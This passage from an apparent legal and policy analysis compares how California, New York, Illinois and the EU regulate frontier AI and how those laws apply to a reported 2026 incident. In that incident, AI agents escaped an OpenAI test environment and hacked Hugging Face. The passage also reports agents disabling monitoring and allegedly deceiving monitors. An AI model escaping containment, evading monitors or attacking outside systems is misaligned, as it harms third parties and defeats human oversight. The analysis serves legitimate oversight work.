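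Industry opposition probably explains the missing powers better. After the veto, CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom and said SB 1047 "would have stifled AI innovation". Newsom raised the same worry in his veto message, but only as a possible drawback of regulating by size.

### SB 53 in the summer of 2025

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group to study how to regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led it. The group's final report, in June 2025, emphasized transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, was meant to put the report's recommendations into law. From the start, it relied on disclosure and did not provide for release bans or injunctions.

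In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) strengthened the bill by adding annual audits, in which a third party would check whether a developer followed its own safety protocol. It delayed the audits until 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the field. Developers would also have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but unlike SB 1047, the bill didn't require them to have that ability.

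By September 5 the legislature had cut much of this. According to the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), amendments made "to address opposition concerns" removed the audits, lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and added the good-faith exemption for false statements.

The Attorney General also lost the power to update the law's definition of covered companies. The July draft had let the Attorney General revise it by regulation every year, but required the legislature's consent to add less well-resourced developers. The Department of Technology now only makes recommendations to the legislature. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, as the committee expects they may, the law will not cover those models until legislators act.

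Reducing the fine may have mattered least, although the fine attracted the most attention. The example company with $20 billion in turnover takes in $10 million in about four and a half hours, so even the higher maximum would rarely have changed a decision about releasing a model. The state would have learned from the audits about violations it otherwise has little chance of discovering.

Other cuts weakened the duty to explain itself:

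- The July draft made any theft of a model's weights a reportable incident. The final law covers theft only if it leads to death or injury.
- Developers would have had to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use. They now send the state confidential summaries.
- The draft protected contractors who reported dangers. The final law protects only employees, so outside testers and auditors lost that protection.

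The change to incident reports seems the most harmful, because a state that learned of a theft quickly could warn others and help find the thieves.

The trade groups still called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. Their complaint is partly reasonable for late or incomplete documents, though the law scales the fine to the severity of the violation. The committee cautioned that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

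Anthropic supported the bill, praising its reliance on disclosure rather than the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." It argued that without such a law, companies would face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete. But the San Francisco Public Press reported that California had weakened its law after lobbying by the technology industry and had traded away provisions on safety and liability (Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*).

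SB 53 closely resembles half of what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. Companies write their own plans, the state penalizes them for lying about the plans or departing from them, and they have 15 days to report an incident, the deadline Anthropic had asked for. The law omits the other half, liability when a weak plan contributes to a catastrophe. Anthropic had warned in an August 2024 letter that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval.

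### The RAISE Act and Governor Hochul

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act to make developers have a safety plan, have a third party review it, disclose serious incidents, and not fire employees who report risks. Legislators removed the third-party review and the whistleblower protections before passing the bill in June 2025. Bores's office thought New York's labour law already covered most of the conduct the whistleblower section addressed.

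The 2025 RAISE text still gave regulators considerable powers. It barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Attorney General could seek injunctions and had access to unredacted safety protocols.

The governor could change the act after the legislature had voted because New York allows "chapter amendments". The governor and legislative leaders agree on changes, the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature then passes a second bill that makes the changes. According to MultiState, Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the act unless she could replace its whole text with California's law, and Bores negotiated a compromise. In her signing memorandum, Hochul wrote that the original act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity"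 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)).

That complaint fits the release ban, since "unreasonable risk" is open to dispute. It fits the fines much less well, because a $10 million cap is as specific as a $1 million cap.

The compromise removed the release ban and the injunction, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. In return, New York gained the office in the Department of Financial Services, with its rulemaking power and filing condition. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that the department may try to lead on AI as it has on cybersecurity.

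The ban by itself would have done little, since each developer would have judged whether it covered its own models, but the injunction would have let the Attorney General ask a judge to take a dangerous model off the market. New York replaced that serious but rarely usable power with an office that can monitor developers every day and require more information from all of them. The office will probably be more useful in an ordinary year, but the state will be worse off without the injunction if it ever finds that a model on sale is dangerous.

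Bores said the law had "raised the floor" for AI safety legislation, and OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for it, according to Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the California and New York laws a "starting point, not the finish line". Despite the concessions, lobbying groups promised to increase pressure on lawmakers who regulate AI. A political fund called Leading the Future had already said it would target Bores's campaign for Congress.

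### Before and after

The table compares the March 2024 version of SB 1047, the summer 2025 drafts of SB 53 and the 2025 RAISE text with their final versions. The final version of SB 1047 is the one Newsom vetoed.

| Kind of power | Bill | Earlier text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to explain | SB 1047 | Sworn certification to a new state division | Signed statement to the Attorney General; redacted protocol for the public |
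| | SB 53 | Protocol in "specific detail"; public assessments of internal use; report of any theft of weights | Framework on ten topics; confidential summaries of internal use; report of theft only after death or injury |
| | RAISE Act | Protocol before release; Attorney General can see the unredacted version | Detailed framework; confidential summaries of internal use; office can add reporting duties |
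| Power to check | SB 1047 | State accredits outside certifiers | Compulsory annual audits under binding state rules |
| | SB 53 | Annual audits from 2030 | None |
| | RAISE Act | Annual audits in the bill as introduced; none in the 2025 text | None |
| Penalties | SB 1047 | 10%, then 30%, of development cost excluding labour; perjury for false certification | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training compute, only after harm or imminent risk |
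| | SB 53 | Up to $10 million; no good-faith exemption | Up to $1 million; good-faith exemption |
| | RAISE Act | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement |
| Corrective power | SB 1047 | Court orders, including deletion, after harm or imminent risk | Injunction for any violation |
| | SB 53 | None | None |
| | RAISE Act | Injunction | None |
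| Power to stop release | SB 1047 | Ban on training or releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Ban on release and most internal use, but not on training |
| | SB 53 | None | None |
| | RAISE Act | Ban on release | None; filing condition only |

### Did the bills move steadily from stopping to explaining?

As introduced, SB 1047 would have banned training some models, while the amended RAISE Act lets a company release any model as long as it has completed the required paperwork. Those two bills alone make it look as though American legislators steadily gave up on stopping dangerous models and settled for making companies explain themselves.

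The steps in between fit this pattern less well. Legislators strengthened SB 1047 in June 2024 by adding the auditor's certificate. The August amendments weakened its fines but also required developers to publish their safety protocols. SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own framework even if nobody is hurt, a penalty the final SB 1047 lacked. The cuts to SB 53 reduced what companies had to explain, but they removed no power to stop a release because the bill had none.

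The 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act left supervision to the Attorney General, who has many other laws to enforce. The amended act created an office for supervision, which is stronger evidence that amendments did not steadily weaken these laws.

Illinois's SB 315 then required audits, which California and New York had both dropped. In January 2026, MultiState predicted that safety advocates would push to add audits to the existing laws. The Illinois audits start in 2028, two years before those in the SB 53 draft would have begun. Like the audits in that draft, they will mainly check whether a company follows its own plan, which makes them less demanding than the audits in SB 1047.

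The powers that returned all let regulators ask questions or carry out checks. No state has restored the release ban or the injunction, which were dropped on the two occasions when a governor could refuse to sign. With only three states and two such occasions, this may reflect the views of two governors more than a national trend. One of them, Newsom, has since changed course. His recommendations of November 2026 would let California order an emergency shutdown, a power that even the most demanding versions of SB 1047 reserved for a court.

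## The powers in use: the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and enforcement so far

Newsom changed course after several incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests and attacked other organizations' computers. The best-known case happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing two models, one unreleased, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

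California later alleged that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). Hugging Face's investigation found that the agents had reached five customer datasets and indicated that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. It announced the incident on July 21.

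The break-in is a good test of what the frontier AI laws let officials do after a warning. A model escaped its developer's control, which is one of the dangers legislators had in mind, but it did fairly little damage.

### Was the break-in reportable in California?

In July, California's SB 53 was the only law in force that required developers to report incidents to an American state. The table compares the law's four kinds of critical safety incident with what happened.

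| Reportable event under SB 53 | The July break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury | No reported injury, and no sign that the agents took a frontier model's weights |
| A catastrophic risk that materializes and causes harm | Far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Clear loss of control, but no reported injury |
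| A model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

California judged that the break-in fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That is clearly right for the first three categories, but less clear for the fourth.

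OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to find out whether the models would deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. The agents also carried out a cyberattack that no human had directed, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes such attacks if they are destructive enough. The case for applying SB 53 is weakest on deception, because a developer could say that its agents found a security gap and escaped without deceiving it. OpenAI could also argue that an attack on five datasets doesn't show a materially higher risk of a billion-dollar disaster.

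The state's lawsuit is in tension with its view of the reporting threshold. In November the state alleged that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" (quoted in Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents the company used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this during ordinary work, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, their behavior would fit the fourth category better than the July break-in does.

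The lack of a reporting duty mattered little in this case, since OpenAI and Hugging Face both spoke publicly. It mattered more for incidents the public had not heard about. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these cases. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI itself reported the 80 cases, and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. Officials apparently learned of most of the cases only because they asked.

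### Why critics said the law missed it

Pho reported that Senator Wiener called the choice of a narrower law a mistake and said Newsom should have kept to the original bill, SB 1047. In February, however, Wiener had suggested that SB 53 would make a good national standard, though he said it was too early to judge a law that had been in force for a month (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)).

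On September 4, Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws respectively, asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a safety pact among themselves, with independent verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they did so because the technology was likely to advance faster than "the current speed of government action". They said the pact would not replace legislation, but their request for a voluntary agreement within a year of SB 53's signing suggests that they did not expect their own laws to be enough.

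Other critics objected to the whole approach. Branch (2026) argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that developers still largely decide how to test models and which incidents to disclose. OpenAI had deliberately run the test without the models' usual safeguards. Branch overlooks SB 53, which makes a large developer's published framework binding, but is right that the company chooses what goes into the framework.

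*Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a post on AI Central's commentary blog, makes a narrower objection. It argues that a failed test environment caused the break-in, and that the popular remedies of audits, incident reports and a duty of care don't deal with how companies build such environments. This is too sweeping, because a duty of care would cover a badly built test environment, and an auditor could check one if the company's framework described it. But the post identifies a weakness in rules that focus on a model's release, since the danger in July came from models running inside the company with their safeguards off, not from the version customers used.

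Newsom responded on September 18 by ordering the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services to recommend how the state could require companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", have outside evaluators, get their safety frameworks independently verified and build in a "kill switch" (Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). Requiring companies to report loss-of-control incidents would close the reporting gap with a fairly small amendment, which would remove the requirement that somebody be hurt.

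### What New York and Illinois would add

The rest of this comparison is hypothetical. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, the EU's enforcement powers began after the break-in, on August 2, 2026, and SB 1047 never became law.

If the same break-in happened in February 2027, OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report in New York or Illinois either, because both states copied California's definition of an incident. Officials could enforce the two states' 72-hour deadline only if they could show that a model had deceived its developer.

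New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements, and that power seems broad enough to make developers report any escape from a test environment, whether or not anyone is hurt. A developer might object that the legislature had already decided which incidents matter, but the office could answer that lawmakers expressly allowed it to require more. Such a rule could not help with an incident that happened before the office wrote it.

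In Illinois, an annual auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework, including the part on managing the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the company had promised in its framework to monitor agents constantly during tests, and the records showed that agents had escaped and nobody noticed for days, the auditor would have to report the deviation, and the Attorney General could sue. But the audit duty doesn't begin until 2028, and an annual audit might well come after the damage. If the company had promised little about test environments, the auditor would have little to check.

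New York's Attorney General could also use hacking laws, in addition to the frontier AI law. The office has civil authority over hacking, including violations of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). But hacking laws generally punish intentional access, and OpenAI would say that it never meant its agents to access Hugging Face. Courts have hardly begun to consider whether a company intends what its agent does.

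### What the EU could demand

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, a provider has five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of its most capable models. The Hugging Face break-in, a two-and-a-half-day attack by hundreds of agents, would probably have counted even though SB 53 didn't cover it, because the code doesn't require anyone to be injured.

The European Commission could not have compelled OpenAI to answer questions about the July break-in until August 2. It might then have asked how OpenAI had isolated the test, what its monitoring had recorded, and how often agents had escaped before. The last question would have covered the 80 incidents that California's investigators learned of, and OpenAI would have risked a fine for an incomplete answer. A fine for the July events themselves would be harder to justify, because the duties already applied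 but the Commission could not yet punish breaches of them.

Another difficulty is that the AI Act may not cover models still in development. OpenAI could therefore have answered questions about its released model and resisted questions about the unreleased one. The Commission might reply that both models worked in the same test environment, and that it could not assess the released model's safety without knowing how OpenAI ran the test.

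If an evaluation had then raised serious concern, the Commission could have requested better isolation and monitoring. Evaluating the released model would have shown how well it hacks but not how well OpenAI contains it, so the Commission would also have needed documents. Withdrawing the model from the market would have made little sense, since the agents escaped from a laboratory test and no customer was involved.

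### What SB 1047 could have allowed

Wiener's criticism is strongest on incident reporting. If the models were large and expensive enough for SB 1047 to cover them, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in to California's Attorney General within 72 hours. The safety incidents listed in the bill included a critical failure of controls and a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request. OpenAI could have disputed only whether the event had "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm.

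The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction on the ground that OpenAI had not taken reasonable care. The state would have argued that OpenAI ran a dangerous test with safeguards off in an environment that was not sealed. OpenAI would have replied that the duty covered only critical harm, and that a breach of five datasets proved little about whether it had taken reasonable care to prevent such harm. A judge who accepted the state's argument could have ordered OpenAI to isolate its tests better, even if OpenAI had not promised to do so in its safety protocol.

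The bill's release ban probably would not have applied, because it exempted models used only for training or reasonable evaluation. To use the ban, the state would have had to persuade a court that this evaluation was unreasonable. The main fine required harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, and the agents' use of stolen credentials might have met that condition.

SB 1047 might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI believed its test environment was isolated, and might have said so honestly in the safety protocol the bill would have required. An auditor with a wide duty to judge the company's safeguards might have spotted the flaw or missed it as OpenAI did. It is more certain that the bill would have given the state an earlier report and a clearer right to go to court afterwards.

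### California's investigation

In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the break-in. He also said that his office was examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. On September 29 or 30 (accounts differ), his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for information. The California Department of Justice described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company, and said that it was also monitoring whether the rest of the AI industry was complying with California law.

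The department's announcement of the subpoena does not cite a statute. SB 53 is an unlikely basis, because it gives the Attorney General no express power to demand documents. The subpoena probably rests on California's Government Code, which lets the heads of state departments, including the Attorney General, subpoena records when they investigate matters within their jurisdiction. If the recipient refuses, they can ask a court to enforce the subpoena. This general power doesn't depend on whether a company has broken a reporting duty, so the gap in SB 53's definition of an incident did not stop the investigation. Because of that gap, however, the state began by asking about events it had first learned of from the companies' announcements.

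OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information and had already strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organizations and published its findings (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The two sides later disagreed about how far it had cooperated. Bonta's office said OpenAI had not answered "detailed questions", the Los Angeles Times reported, and CyberScoop reported that the state accused the company of stonewalling (*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). Yet the state's best evidence, the count of more than 80 incidents, came from OpenAI, so the company must have answered at least some of the questions.

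A subpoena is slower than a formal EU request because a company can negotiate its scope or contest it in court before risking any punishment. California did not wait, and sued less than seven weeks after serving its subpoena.

### The lawsuit

The state filed its case on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, but not SB 53.

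Under the first claim, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices and let agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. According to the complaint, the company assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight, but in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI itself.

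The second claim treats unsafe testing as a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with the rights of a whole community or a large number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, government bodies and people online outweighs any benefit to society.

The nuisance claim is more interesting for frontier AI law because a court would look at whether OpenAI's conduct was itself unreasonable, a test close to the duty of reasonable care in the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. The state wouldn't have to show that OpenAI broke a promise or misled anyone. The claim is also riskier for the state, since judges have little precedent for treating a company's internal software tests as a nuisance. OpenAI can argue that a court has nothing left to stop because it has since built more isolated test environments and tightened internet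 access. The state can point to the October disclosure about agents disabling their monitoring.

OpenAI replied publicly that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the big AI companies had found (CBS News). Similar problems at other companies would not excuse a misleading statement, but they might matter to the nuisance claim, because a court could compare OpenAI's precautions with its competitors'.

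Bonta could also have built a case on SB 53. The assurance of strict control might be a materially false statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI's framework promised safeguards for internal use and OpenAI didn't apply them, that would be a separate violation. But the case would have been harder in some ways, because the state would have had to connect the statements to the statute's narrow definition of catastrophic risk and answer the defence of reasonable good faith. OpenAI could also have argued that a test isn't "internal use". And SB 53 provides only for a fine, while the general laws let a judge order a change in conduct.

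The state asks the court to order the defendants to end the alleged practices, abate the nuisance, pay restitution and surrender any profits from the violations. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. If it counted each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, they would owe $3.5 million. Counting every person whom OpenAI's assurances misled would produce a far larger total, though the state would have to show who heard those assurances. The orders to end the practices and abate the nuisance matter more than the penalties, because they could require safer testing. No court has ruled on any part of the case.

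### Other enforcement to December 2026

California's reliance on general law is typical. States have sued AI companies over harmful chatbot conversations, and a few have filed or are considering cases over agents that broke into other organizations' websites. Attorneys general have generally brought these cases under broader consumer-protection laws, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The Associated Press reported that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over its chatbot when California filed its case.

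Officials elsewhere have mostly been asking questions. Iowa's Attorney General, Brenna Bird, leads a group of 15 states seeking information from OpenAI about the break-in. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, is conducting an industry-wide inquiry that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* called it the first official American enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents. None of these inquiries depends on a frontier AI statute.

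The European Commission sent its first binding requests for information under the AI Act in August 2026, the month it gained the power to do so. A binding request is a step up from the informal talks that the Commission calls its "first tool of choice", but it doesn't mean the Commission suspects a breach. Because the Commission must keep the answers confidential, outsiders may not learn whether the requests achieved anything unless it takes a further step, such as an evaluation or a fine.

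By early December 2026, no penalty or court order under SB 53 had been made public, nor had any fine or formal demand for corrective measures under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. No penalties were possible under the New York and Illinois laws, because their duties had not begun. Of the four kinds of power in these laws, officials had publicly used only the power to require explanations. This means little for the EU, because the Commission had held its powers for only four months. The absence of an SB 53 case is more significant, since California's law had been in force for eleven months and was available throughout the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex, Hugging Face and Astra.

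New York has started preparing earlier. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act. The unit will also enforce other laws on chatbots, data security and synthetic media, propose new policies, and give technical help to investigators across the office. In September, James had urged AI industry workers to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity. Their reports may be the unit's best source of cases, though the RAISE Act itself doesn't protect employees who make them.

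### Staff and money

Officials who can demand an explanation need staff who can understand it. In late November, about five weeks before the RAISE Act was due to take effect, James's office was still recruiting lawyers for the ASSET Unit, according to Legal 500. The unit's wide remit also includes scams and chatbot complaints, which are far more common than frontier model incidents and could take up much of its staff's time.

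New York's other office, in the Department of Financial Services, has more secure funding because large frontier developers must pay its running costs. Its budget therefore won't compete directly with schools or hospitals. However, a handful of companies will finance their own supervisor, and they may object to the cost if the office hires many experts.

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the Attorney General's lawyers bring cases. The OpenAI complaint lists eight lawyers under Bonta's name. That is a large team for one lawsuit, and it would be hard to assemble as many for each of several companies at once. The Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for AI auditors and set up their registry, and it had about two months to help produce Newsom's recommendations.

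The Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues lists how to triage incident information among the choices that will shape California's oversight for years. Triage will become harder if the legislature widens the definition of a reportable incident. If SB 53 had required a report of every loss of control, OpenAI alone might have sent the state more than 80, and someone would have had to separate an agent that opened the wrong website from one that attacked a company. Without extra staff, the state could overlook the serious reports. It could reduce the load by asking for immediate reports of attacks on outsiders and a regular summary of the rest.

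The European Commission says that its AI Office has set up the structures and competencies it needs to use its powers, but does not give the office's staff numbers or budget. Every formal evaluation will take specialists' time away from the office's continuing talks with providers. The Commission can bring in independent experts to evaluate a model, which eases the shortage of specialists if enough experts have no ties to the companies.

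### Federal efforts to override state laws

State enforcement also depends on the federal government leaving the laws in place. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that sought a uniform national AI policy and discouraged states from making their own. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Wiener called it "outrageous" for the federal government to refuse to regulate AI and tell the states to do the same, Broadband Breakfast reported.

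An executive order can't repeal a state statute. To displace SB 53, the administration would need an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation that conflicts with it, or a court ruling that it violates the Constitution. None of these appears to have happened. On November 27, Crowell & Moring still expected the RAISE Act to take effect on January 1, and described the California, New York and Illinois laws as creating a national standard in practice. The threat of litigation may still influence officials, who have to consider whether their first case under a new statute would invite a challenge to the whole statute.

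The Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws has stalled, and Congress remains divided over whether a federal law should override them. The California Department of Justice says that Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to prevent state regulation. In September, he also joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers. These positions are consistent because a federal law can set a minimum and let states go further.

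How much power the states lose would depend on the wording of any override. A clause that displaced state laws on frontier models would remove SB 53's duties but might leave the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, on which the OpenAI lawsuit rests. A clause covering any state action over AI development could end that lawsuit too. Industry will want the broader clause, because the only state case so far over the break-in that asks a judge to change how a developer tests its models was brought under general laws.

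Overriding the state laws could still leave the public better protected if Congress put something stronger in their place. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a dangerous model, for example, goes well beyond anything in the three state laws. It would be worse for oversight if a federal law replaced the state duties with voluntary promises. The accord that six technology companies signed with Trump on September 29 commits them to "robust internal controls", but because it is voluntary, officials couldn't use it to demand an answer or punish a false one.
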